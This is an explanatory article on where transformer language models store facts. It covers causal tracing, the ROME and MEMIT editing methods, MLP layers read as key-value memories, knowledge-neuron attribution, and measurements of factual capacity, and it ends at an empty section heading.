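# Where language models store facts: key-value memories, knowledge neurons and the evidence from editing

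## What would it mean to say where a language model stores a fact?

A language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a text and computes, for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Training on very large amounts of text enables these models to recall many facts. After "The Space Needle is in the city of", even a fairly small model from 2021 ranks "Seattle" as the most likely next word. No programmer entered that fact, so it must be stored somehow in the billions of numbers that training adjusted. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tried to find out where.

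This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave the field's most influential answer in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They argued that certain middle layers recall facts about a subject, and that changing a single layer can rewrite a fact. Other researchers have since made successful edits in layers where the fact did not seem to be, and have found facts that appear to depend on many layers at once. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about the word "stored", which covers several different claims. These claims are hard to distinguish without knowing what parts a model has.

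### One prompt from start to finish

Nearly all current language models are transformers, as are the two models used in much of the early work on how models store facts, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Both are tiny by 2026 standards, but GPT-J serves well as an example.

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, the units that the model processes. Most common words are one token, but "Needle" becomes two, "Need" and "le". The Space Needle prompt therefore has nine tokens, and the last token of its subject is "le". This matters because much of the evidence about facts concerns the subject's last token.

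Each token then gets a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the nine vectors pass through GPT-J's 28 layers. Each layer produces a new vector for every token, called the hidden state. One run of this prompt therefore produces a nine-by-28 grid of hidden states, in addition to the nine starting vectors. Each layer has two components, an attention layer and an MLP layer.

The attention layer consists of attention heads that operate in parallel. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), their basic function is to copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. In models like GPT-J, they only copy information forward through the text. The hidden state at "le" can contain information about "The Space Need" but not about "city", which comes later, so anything the model retrieves at "le" is retrieved without information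 about the question.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, also called a feed-forward layer, processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a first weight matrix, which typically makes it four times as long, applies a simple non-linear function to every number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that restores its original length. Each unit in the long middle vector is a neuron. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, define a neuron as a pair of vectors: one from the first matrix, which detects a pattern, and one from the second, which the layer adds to its output in proportion to the neuron's activation. Many researchers read these pairs as the keys and values of a lookup table, and most claims about fact storage start from that reading.

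Both components add their output to the vector that is already there. For token *i* and layer *l*,

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where *h* is the hidden state, *a* the output of the attention layer and *m* the output of the MLP layer. Apply this 28 times and the last hidden state is the starting vector plus everything that 28 attention layers and 28 MLP layers have added. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The additive structure is also a large part of why localization looks feasible at all: if the final state is a sum, one can at least ask which terms brought in "Seattle".

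The prediction comes from a single hidden state, the last one at "of". A final matrix turns that state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a probability of 0.923 for "Seattle". If the model retrieved the city at "le", attention heads must have copied it to "of".

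*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how newer models vary the parts. Llama 3 has gated MLP layers, which multiply two intermediate vectors. DeepSeek-V3 has many alternative MLPs in a layer and runs only a few of them for each token. Both models still use the running sum.

Some papers number layers from 0 and others from 1, so the same layer can have different numbers in different papers. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, report that MEMIT, an editing method that spreads its changes over several layers, alters layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. Hase and colleagues number the model's layers from 1 to 28, so they give the same six layers as 4 to 9.

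### Weights and activations

The matrices in all these components consist of weights, which training sets and which then stay the same whatever the prompt. Activations, which include the hidden states and the outputs of heads and neurons, are computed anew on each run and then discarded. Until someone asks about the Space Needle, the fact can only be in the weights. During a run on that question, it also appears in some form in the activations.

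Experiments also differ in whether they change activations or weights. In causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to map factual recall, experimenters corrupt the subject in the input, restore one hidden state at a time, and measure how far the right answer recovers. This leaves the model's weights unchanged. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes a weight matrix, which affects every later prompt. Yona and colleagues use only reversible changes to activations so that they can study access to a fact during recall separately from lasting edits. This distinction matters because showing that a hidden state strongly affects an answer doesn't establish which weights produced that state.

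### What counts as a fact, and as a changed fact

Nearly all of this research represents facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, city, Seattle). A prompt gives the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object. These triples cover only a small part of what people ordinarily call knowledge. Meng and colleagues did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and they point out that their edits work in only one direction. An edit that places the Space Needle in Paris does not change the model's answer to a prompt about Seattle's landmark; changing that answer takes a second edit.

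Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records, to test edits. Each record pairs a true fact with a false replacement. One record, for example, changes the location of Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow. It also contains two paraphrases of the prompt and ten prompts about neighbours, which are other subjects, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, for which the old answer is true and should stay. The replacements are false because it would be too easy to change the model's answer to one it already rates as likely. The neighbours are similar to the edited subject because an edit is most likely to affect related subjects. Meng and colleagues found that an older benchmark, zsRE, detects damage poorly because it checks for side effects with a randomly chosen unrelated fact.

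Such a record provides three measures of an edit. *Edit success* is the extent to which the edited model gives the new answer, Glasgow, to the prompt used for the edit. *Generalization* is the extent to which it gives that answer to the paraphrases. *Specificity* is the extent to which it still gives the old answers for the neighbours.

Generalization matters because a model can learn a string of words without learning much else. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes knowing that Paris is France's capital as knowledge, and recalling one exact sentence that says so as memorization. If an edited model answers Glasgow to one wording of a question and Ankara to the next, the edit has changed something closer to the sentence than to the fact.

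Scores from different papers are not interchangeable. Meng and colleagues' main score for edit success is the share of records in which the new answer is more likely than the old one after the edit. Hase and colleagues measure the rise in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise. Suppose an edit raises the probability of the new answer, Glasgow, from 0.01 to 0.30, while the probability of the old answer, Ankara, falls to 0.25. This edit counts as a complete success on the first measure but scores 0.29 on the second. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL already preferred the false object in 22.2% of the records Meng and colleagues tested, and it preferred the true one for only 78.1% of the neighbour prompts, so the baselines are not 0 and 100%.

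### Four questions in one

"Where is the fact stored?" can mean any of the following:

- Which weights encode it?
- Which hidden states carry it during a run?
- Which components change the answer when an experimenter disturbs them?
- Where does a change to the weights alter the answer best?

These are easy to confuse, so take an artificial case. Suppose that only the MLP in layer 6 of GPT-J encodes the Space Needle's city, and that it adds this information at "le" on each run. The residual stream keeps what layers add, so every later hidden state at "le" may carry the city. The later states at "of" may carry it too, once attention heads have copied it there. Dozens of hidden states could then carry the fact, even though only one MLP encodes it.

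Disturbing components to see whether recall fails can pick out even more components, including some that don't store the fact. An early layer that combines "Need" and "le" into a recognizable landmark may contain nothing about Seattle, but damaging it still prevents the model from giving the answer. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, allow that a layer they find necessary for recall may extract the answer from the weights, prepare the hidden state for the extraction, or convert an extracted answer into a usable form. The method can also miss layers that do store the fact. If two layers encode the same fact, disturbing either one may change nothing, because the other makes up for it.

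Layer 6 is not necessarily the best layer to edit. A strong enough vector from layer 9 might outweigh what layer 6 has added. Hase and colleagues concluded from their experiments that causal tracing is a way to find where hidden states carry a fact, which is a different question from where best to intervene.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found an example of the gap in a different behaviour, truthfulness. They picked 24 single attention heads at random in a 7-billion-parameter model and searched for the best possible edit at each. Editing any one of five of these heads worked as well as training the whole model to be truthful, so none of the five can be the one place where the model encodes truthfulness. Truthfulness is much broader than a single fact, such as the location of a tower, so the result applies to single facts only by analogy. But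 it does show that a successful edit at one place is not enough to conclude that the model encodes the behaviour there.

Most people mean encoding when they say "stored", and experiments mostly reach it indirectly, through the other three questions. Even for one fact, the question of where it is encoded may not have a single answer. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that different parameters support the same fact under different tasks. The locations that causal tracing identifies also depend on what is traced. When *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?* (2024) traced the relation instead of the subject, the method pointed to higher MLP layers and to attention layers from the middle upwards, whereas earlier work had pointed to lower MLP layers.

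### Localized or distributed

A fact is localized if a small part of the model is responsible for it, and distributed if many parts share responsibility. Neither term has a set threshold, and some versions of the localized view are stronger than others. Meng and colleagues place facts in the MLP layers, in a middle range of depth, at the last token of the subject. Their hypothesis is less specific about the layer within that range. The outputs of several layers add up, and they conjecture that any one of those layers could hold any fact.

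For 131 of 200 well-known people and places, Yona and colleagues found a single neuron in Qwen2.5-7B whose suppression badly damaged recall about that subject without disrupting the model generally. Nearly all the neurons their search picked out are in the first six layers. The effect was weaker in the other models they tried. Such a neuron also gives access to everything about Barack Obama, for example, rather than holding one fact about him.

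However, Hochman and colleagues report that in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts need several layers, often with gaps between them. They also report that for most facts, at least one other set of layers works.

The two views make different predictions for each of the four questions.

| Question | If the fact is localized | If the fact is distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Which weights encode it? | A few neurons, or the MLP layers in a narrow range, whatever the wording or task | Weights in many layers, as fragments or as copies |
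| Which hidden states carry it? | None before a certain layer, then a sudden onset | A gradual build-up over many layers |
| Which components change the answer when disturbed? | A few, with large effects confined to that fact or subject | Many with modest effects, or none singly because others compensate |
| Where does a weight change work best? | At the layer that encodes the fact, which may differ from fact to fact | At many layers about equally well, or wherever the method happens to work best |

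Disturbing one layer at a time can give opposite results for two models in which a fact is equally spread out. If each of five layers holds an indispensable fragment of the fact, damage to any of them spoils the answer, so all five look important. If each holds a full copy, damage to any one of them doesn't change the answer, so none looks important. Barez and colleagues warn that even when a single component does stand out, it may account for only a small part of the mechanism.

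The prediction about editing is the weakest of the four. A successful edit far from the supposed location counts against localization only if edits replace what the model has stored. If an edit can instead override a stored fact, the old fact may remain intact in one layer while a change in another layer determines the answer.

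## How can an MLP layer act as a key-value memory?

The computation of any MLP layer can be written in terms of keys and values, with one pair for each neuron, even if the weights are random. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) goes further and claims that in trained models, each key detects a pattern in the text and its value favours the words likely to come next. This claim needed an experiment because it doesn't follow from the algebra.

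### The layer as a weighted sum

Leaving out some constant terms, an MLP layer computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(x \cdot K^\top) \cdot V$$

Here *x* is the vector that enters the layer for one token. *K* is the first weight matrix and *V* the second, and both have one row per neuron. Multiplying *x* by *K*ᵀ gives one number per neuron, the dot product of *x* with that neuron's row of *K*. The more closely the two vectors point in the same direction, the larger this number is. The function *f* then acts on each number separately. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. The last multiplication adds up the rows of *V*, each weighted by its neuron's number:

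$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The row *k* is the neuron's key, the row *v* is its value, and *f*(*x*·*k*) is its coefficient. Attention heads also have keys and values, but those are unrelated to these.

Geva and colleagues compared this formula with that of a neural memory, an earlier kind of network with an explicit store of keys and values:

$$\mathrm{MN}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(x \cdot K^\top) \cdot V$$

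Only the function in the middle differs. Softmax makes all coefficients positive and makes them sum to one, so a better match for one key lowers the coefficients of the rest. In an MLP layer, each coefficient depends only on its own key.

For example, a toy layer might have three neurons. Each input is two numbers, and each value is a pair of scores, one for the word Paris and one for Rome. (In a real model, a value is as long as a hidden state, and the model's final matrix turns it into word scores.) The input here is (1, 0).

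| Neuron | Key | Value (Paris, Rome) | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | (0, 0.5) |

The contributions add up to (2, 0.5), which softmax turns into a probability of about 82% for Paris. Neuron 3 is a source of error for this input, and switching it off raises the probability to about 88%. For the input (0, 1), however, neuron 3 is part of the stored answer and raises the probability of Rome from about 88% to about 92%.

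This overlap is related to the choice of *f*. With ReLU, the input (1, 0) gives neuron 1 twice the coefficient of neuron 3, and the ratio stays the same if the input is ten times as strong. With the exponential function that softmax uses, the ratio would rise from about 1.6 to about 148, and the layer would come close to picking a single entry. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI models, reports a hypothesis that MLP layers use the less precise function because it lets unrelated facts share keys. If so, the overlap would help a layer store more facts.

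In the gated MLP layers of newer models, each neuron uses two vectors instead of one to compute its coefficient from the input. The coefficient can be negative, in which case the layer subtracts the neuron's value. The output is still a weighted sum of values, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) applies the same analysis to gated layers.

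### Why the algebra is not enough

The formula by itself is weak evidence, because so much else fits it. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, point out that the inventors of the transformer had already noted the resemblance in an appendix to one version of their 2017 paper. They also show that a key-value reading is available for any linear layer that gradient descent has trained. Each training step adds to the weight matrix the product of an input *x* and an error signal *e*, so the finished layer computes

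$$Wx = W_0 x + \sum_t (x_t \cdot x)\, e_t$$

where *W*₀ is the matrix before training. On this reading, the keys are all the inputs that the layer received in training and the values are the corrections that followed. A small classifier of handwritten digits that Irie and colleagues trained has 384,000 such pairs in each layer. They note that this way of splitting up a layer isn't unique either. ROME relies on yet another one, which treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as an associative memory.

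The function *f* acts on each neuron's number separately, so mixing neurons together usually changes what the layer computes. This makes individual neurons a sensible place to look for meaningful units, but a fact could still be a combination of many neurons.

### What the keys respond to

Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of more than 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Each MLP layer has 4,096 neurons, for a total of 65,536, and the researchers picked ten per layer at random. For each of these 160 neurons, they computed the key's coefficient after every token of every training sentence and kept the 25 sentence beginnings with the highest coefficients. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25 and labelled each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated word,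 or semantic, such as a shared topic.

The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings fitted at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common in higher layers. One key in layer 1 responds to text that ends in "substitutes", one in layer 6 to military text that ends in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. An automated test on 1,600 keys was consistent with this shift from shallow to semantic patterns. Deleting the last token of a text affected the key's coefficient more than deleting the first, but deleting the last token had less effect in the upper layers, where keys seem to depend less on the exact final word.

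The standard for a pattern was fairly low, since it had to appear in only three of a key's 25 texts and only one student looked at each key. The keys averaged 3.6 patterns each, which suggests that many do not detect any single thing. Geva and colleagues print all 25 texts for one key in layer 5. Of these, 21 end in "press", and the key responds to the word both in the sense of pressing a button and in the sense of talking to the press.

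Most of these patterns are also not facts. To store the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, a layer needs something that responds to the Space Needle in particular, but the published examples are words, topics and types of phrase. The closest to a fact is a key in layer 10 that responds to statements that someone or something belongs to a group, a relation with no particular subject. A random sample of 160 keys could easily miss keys for individual subjects, and the study was not designed to find them.

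### From values to a prediction

To read the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the model's final matrix, as if it were a last hidden state. They checked whether the top-scoring token matched the one that followed the text that most strongly activated its key. The tokens almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate rose from layer 11, reaching 3.5%. With a vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens, the rate expected by chance is 0.0004%.

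Keys and values in the upper layers are clearly connected, but even at the peak more than 96% of neurons fail the test, which is strict because only one token counts as correct. The researchers also took the 100 values with the most confident top tokens and compared each with its key's 50 strongest texts. For 46 of the values, the top token was the correct next token in at least one text. The best published example is a value in layer 15 whose top token is "part". Its key responds to phrases such as "owing in large", and "part" comes next in 92% of the 50 texts.

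However, this test would miss many stored facts. The word after "The Space Needle" is usually something like "is", and "Seattle" comes later if at all. If an MLP layer adds the city at the last token of the subject, as Meng and colleagues argue, the value has to provide information that attention heads then carry to a later position. Low agreement in the lower and middle layers is therefore not evidence against fact storage. Geva and colleagues suggest that agreement may also be low there because the lower layers write in a form that the final matrix cannot translate.

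Their next experiment is harder to reconcile with a simple table, where one key matches and one value comes back. They ran the model on 4,000 sentence beginnings it had not trained on and found that between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, or roughly 400 to 2,000, were active at once. In every layer, for at least about 68% of the examples, the layer's top word was not the top word of any of its neurons.

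Adding neurons' scores together can make a word the layer's top word even if no single neuron scores it highest. Suppose one neuron gives Paris a score of 2 and France 1.5, while another gives Lyon 2 and France 1.5. The totals are 3 for France and 2 for each city, so France is the layer's top word, but a list of each neuron's top word would not include it.

In the remaining cases, at least one neuron shared the layer's top word. The word to be predicted in these cases was often a very common one, such as "the" or "of" (60%), or the text was shorter than five tokens (43%). Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may store very common patterns and that everything else requires a combination of neurons. If so, the location of a particular landmark would probably involve several neurons, but the experiment tested next words in general, so it can't show whether this is true of facts.

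The layer's output is then added to a residual stream that often already has a top-ranked word. In most examples, that word stayed on top after the addition, even when the MLP layer had ranked another word first. When the top word did change, it rarely changed to the layer's top word, and more often to one that neither the stream nor the layer had ranked first. The effect of a single MLP layer on the answer therefore depends on what is already in the stream.

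### Neurons compared with learned features

Much recent interpretability research has moved away from neurons as its basic units. Researchers instead train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs a model's activations from a small number of active "features", chosen from many thousands. They hope each feature will have one clear meaning. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. In October 2025, Ye and colleagues tested whether these features are easier to interpret than the MLP layer's own keys and values, using five models with up to 9 billion parameters.

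The differences were mostly small. In one test, a language model describes a feature from some texts, then predicts which other texts will activate it. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the neurons scored 0.71 and the features of a sparse autoencoder scored 0.78. The neurons' score rose to 0.77 when Ye and colleagues kept only the ten most active for each token. But neurons in a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing, scored 0.68, so most of each score is little evidence of what the model has learned.

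Another test, RAVEL, measures whether changing a feature can alter one fact about an entity, such as Japan's capital, without altering others, such as its continent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the neurons scored 0.012 for changing the intended attribute and the sparse autoencoder scored 0.002. Both scored high for leaving the other attributes unchanged (0.95 and 0.99), but this is easy for a change that has almost no effect. At least in this layer, neither neurons nor learned features gave much control over individual facts.

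One of the researchers also judged 50 units of each kind by hand, reading ten texts per unit without knowing which method it came from. There was no clear pattern for 36 of the neurons, 35 of the sparse autoencoder features and 23 of the transcoder features, although many of the transcoder's readable features tracked something superficial, such as a particular word. The result for neurons is much worse than in the earlier study, where every key had a pattern. The two studies used different models and different criteria. The earlier one required a pattern in at least three of 25 texts, which is far easier to meet than a clear pattern across ten.

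The layer's neurons and the transcoder's features overlap little. The layer has 9,216 neurons and the transcoder has 16,384 features. Only 5.7% of the neurons have a value that points in nearly the same direction as some feature's output vector, and 41% have no counterpart that is even roughly similar. Ye and colleagues could not determine whether the transcoder breaks the neurons' contents into simpler pieces or produces features that the layer doesn't have. Either way, people find the two sets of units about equally readable, so readability alone can't establish that neurons are the units in which a model stores facts.

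### How many facts fit into the weights

Another line of research ignores individual neurons and asks how much factual information a model can hold in total. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. Because the attributes are random, a model cannot work them out and has to store them. A birth city drawn from a list of 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and all the attributes of one person together take 47.6 bits. The capacity ratio, in bits per parameter, is

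$$R = \frac{N}{P}\left[(\log_2 N_0 - b_1) + (\log_2 S_0 - b_2)\right]$$

where *N* is the number of people, *N*₀ the number of possible names, *S*₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes and *P* the number of parameters. The terms *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the model's remaining errors (its losses) on names and attributes, measured in bits. If the model recalls every attribute perfectly, *b*₂ is zero and each person counts for the full 47.6 bits. The worse the recall, the fewer bits count as stored.

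Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, largely regardless of their depth and width. None stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

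Later measurements give different figures, partly because the models had to memorize different things. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used strings of random tokens. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, used random fact triples and searched for the smallest model that could recall all of them.

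| Source | What the model memorized | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, each fact seen 100 times | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.6 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Fact triples, in the six largest datasets | 2.04 to 2.19 |

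Storing a constant number of bits per parameter is also possible in theory. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reports that a transformer block with a purpose-built MLP layer can store *F* facts using a number of MLP parameters proportional to *F* log *F*.

Models trained on ordinary text probably store far less than this. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful text with seven times as much junk, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20, even though it saw each useful fact 100 times. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the actual capacity for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of parameters, partly because more structured knowledge takes up most of the model's capacity.

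### Why capacity does not show location

The total number of bits a model stores doesn't show which weights store them. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models without MLP layers, and these still reached about 2 bits per parameter with 1,000 exposures per fact. With 100 exposures, they stored fewer bits per parameter than normal models, by a factor of more than 1.5. Attention layers can therefore store facts when a model has no MLP layers, but this doesn't show that they store most of the facts in a model that has both.

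Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, which run only a few of their MLPs for each token, provide some evidence that MLPs store facts. Allen-Zhu and Li found that with 32 experts per layer, capacity per parameter fell by a factor of just 1.3, even though the model used only 8.8% of its parameters for any one token. The parameters outside the experts make up less than 8.8% of the total. If they held all the facts, each would have to store almost nine times as much as a parameter in an ordinary model. It is much more likely that the experts, which are MLPs, hold most of the facts.

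Evidence from commercial-scale models is consistent with this, but less conclusive. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 questions, many about obscure facts. Across 93 models with published weights, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. Among mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, while the number used for each token explained 41%.

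In the experiment by Basareh and colleagues, most of the information must be in the embedding table, the matrix that contains each token's starting vector. Their largest dataset has 49,920 triples, each with an object drawn from 16,640 entities, which comes to about 700,000 bits. The smallest one-layer model that recalled them all had only 4,617 parameters in its attention and MLP layers. Even at 32 bits each, these could hold no more than about 148,000 bits. The embedding table accounted for 99% of the model's parameters. The information is there partly because of the experiment's design, which gave every entity its own token, so the table grew with the number of entities. Real models build most names from tokens that they also use elsewhere, so their embedding tables have much less room for facts about any one subject.

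A model's capacity also doesn't show at what depth a fact becomes available during a run. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, studied models that send their hidden states through the same block of layers several times. These models can memorize about as much as ordinary ones with the same number of parameters. But when the data covered 20,000 invented people, an ordinary model needed 65% of its depth before half of the information it would finally provide was readable from its hidden states, while a model with four loops needed at most 25%. With 100,000 people, the figures were 92% and 65%. When the researchers trained looped models to give the answer after every loop, nearly all of the information was readable after the first loop.

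## Can a single fact be traced to a handful of neurons?

The texts that activate a neuron most strongly show what it responds to, but not whether recalling any particular fact depends on it. A more direct approach starts with a fact and looks for neurons that affect its recall. The best-known method of this kind comes from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021), which calls the neurons it identifies "knowledge neurons" and reports an average of about four per fact.

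### The attribution score

Dai and colleagues studied BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks using the words on both sides, instead of continuing a text. Their version has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total. For the fact (Ireland, capital, Dublin), a prompt might be "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. They applied their method only to neurons at the position of the blank, where BERT predicts the answer.

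Suppose an experimenter sets one neuron's activation to *w* and lets the rest of the model run as usual. Call the resulting probability of the right answer *P*(*w*), and call the neuron's normal activation on this prompt *w*₀. The neuron's attribution score is

$$\mathrm{Attr} = w_0 \int_0^1 P'(\alpha w_0)\, d\alpha$$

The gradient *P*′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the activation. The score adds up these changes as the activation rises from zero to its normal value, a technique known as integrated gradients. A gradient taken only at the normal value can mislead. If the right answer's probability is already close to 1, a small change in the neuron barely affects it, even if removing the neuron would do a lot of damage. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps:

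$$\mathrm{Attr} \approx \frac{w_0}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} P'\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\, w_0\right)$$

The small changes between two points add up to the total change, so the score, as the formula is written, equals *P*(*w*₀) − *P*(0). This is the drop in the right answer's probability when the experimenter sets this one neuron to zero. If the probability is 0.60 normally and 0.45 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.15. The score measures how much the neuron influences the answer, but it does not show whether the neuron contains the fact or affects the answer for some other reason.

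### From scores to a handful

For each prompt, the method keeps the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score. Some of these neurons probably respond to the prompt's grammar or wording, so Dai and colleagues repeated the calculation with other wordings of the same fact, using 8.63 per relation on average. They kept only neurons that passed the cutoff for a large enough share of the wordings.

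They started that share at 70% and moved it up or down by 5 percentage points at a time until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The small number therefore results from how they tuned the method and is not a finding. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, later counted the neurons at the initial 70%. The average was about 0.2 neurons per fact for one relation and more than ten for another.

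With the adjustment, Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact across 27,738 facts and 34 relations. Most of these neurons are in the top layers, perhaps partly because the researchers searched only at the blank, where the top layers are closest to the prediction. This search could not find neurons that retrieve a fact at the last token of the subject, where Meng and colleagues place recall.

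Two facts with different relations shared almost no neurons (0.09 on average), so the method does not return the same neurons for every fact. But two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 on average, so some of the neurons it finds for "Dublin is the capital of Ireland" may have more to do with capitals in general than with Ireland.

### Silencing, doubling and rewriting

Dai and colleagues found that setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the right answer's probability by 29% on average, while doubling their activations raised it by 31%. These are relative changes, so a 29% fall would take a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, which might still leave the right answer ranked first. As a baseline, the researchers also chose neurons by activation alone. Silencing those lowered the probability by only 1.5%, and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.3%. But this baseline is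 easy to beat because it mostly selects neurons that are active whatever the topic. Even two facts with different relations shared an average of 1.92 of the roughly four neurons it selected for each.

The silencing result also largely follows from the method, which selects neurons whose removal lowers the answer's probability. Doubling the activations is a better test because it takes them outside the range the score covers.

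Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on about 210,000 new passages from the web that mention both the subject and the object of a fact, with the object blanked out. The fact's knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these passages, compared with 0.019 on passages that mention only the subject and have a random word blanked out. If the object is "Dublin", a neuron that merely favours that word could show the same difference, since "Dublin" is the missing word only in the first set.

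In the published examples, the neurons for Ireland's capital were most active on a passage that describes Dublin as "the capital and largest city of Ireland", with an average activation of 6.36. Their average activation was 1.27 on a passage about Dublin as an iconic destination in Ireland. The missing word is the same in both passages, which suggests that these neurons also respond to the capital-of relation. The examples don't show whether they would respond just as strongly to Paris as the capital of France.

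Dai and colleagues then tried to change facts by editing the weights. They subtracted the old answer's word vector from the value of each knowledge neuron and added eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and the old answer stopped being the top prediction in 48.5%. The same edit to random neurons never produced the new answer. The knowledge neurons clearly have a strong effect on the output, but adding a large multiple of a word's vector to any neuron active at the blank would favour that word, whether or not the neuron had held the old fact. Random neurons may often be inactive on the prompt, which would make them a weak comparison.

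In the last trial, the researchers tried to erase the model's knowledge of four relations, such as place of birth, by setting the values of each relation's 20 most frequent knowledge neurons to zero. Perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the right words, rose by 37% to 141% for the erased relation and by 1% to 10% for others. This is good evidence that the neurons matter to a type of fact, but it can't show that one person's birthplace has neurons of its own, because the edit affects everyone's.

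### The same method applied to grammar

If the method detects stored facts, it should give a different result for something that isn't a fact. Niu and colleagues applied it to grammatical number in BERT. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ by one word and of which only one is grammatical, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". The method identified one neuron for the singular and another for the plural. It selected the plural neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and never for "this" or "that".

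Silencing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words that were not part of the search, including "two", "both" and "several", and raised that of most singular ones. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but occurs more often with plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words occur together, a pattern that overlaps with the rule of grammar but does not match it.

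Niu and colleagues found that grammatical number was, by their measures, about as localized as many of the factual relations, and that its neurons were in the same top layers. A small set of high-scoring neurons therefore doesn't show that the model has stored a fact there. The method finds whatever affects the missing word and stays the same across the prompts. When the prompts are paraphrases of one fact, this could be the fact, the subject, the relation or the answer word. A neuron specific to the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital would have to respond to prompts about Ireland's capital but not to prompts about Ireland's language, France's capital or James Joyce's birthplace, which is also Dublin. The counts of shared neurons in BERT cover only part of this test.

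The effects were also too small to control the model's choices. Silencing the neurons for grammatical number reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between the right and wrong word. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the success rate of edits to knowledge neurons ranged from 1.66% (GPT-J on CounterFact) to 47.86%, depending on the model and dataset.

Niu and colleagues argue that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge, a conclusion they also draw from tests of ROME. Their neuron experiments show only that this kind of evidence cannot establish that the layers store facts, not that facts are absent from them. Other components may compensate for a silenced neuron, as they may for a damaged layer. BERT usually gets the plural right with its plural neuron silenced, but few would conclude from this that it has no neuron for the plural.

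### Influence without storage

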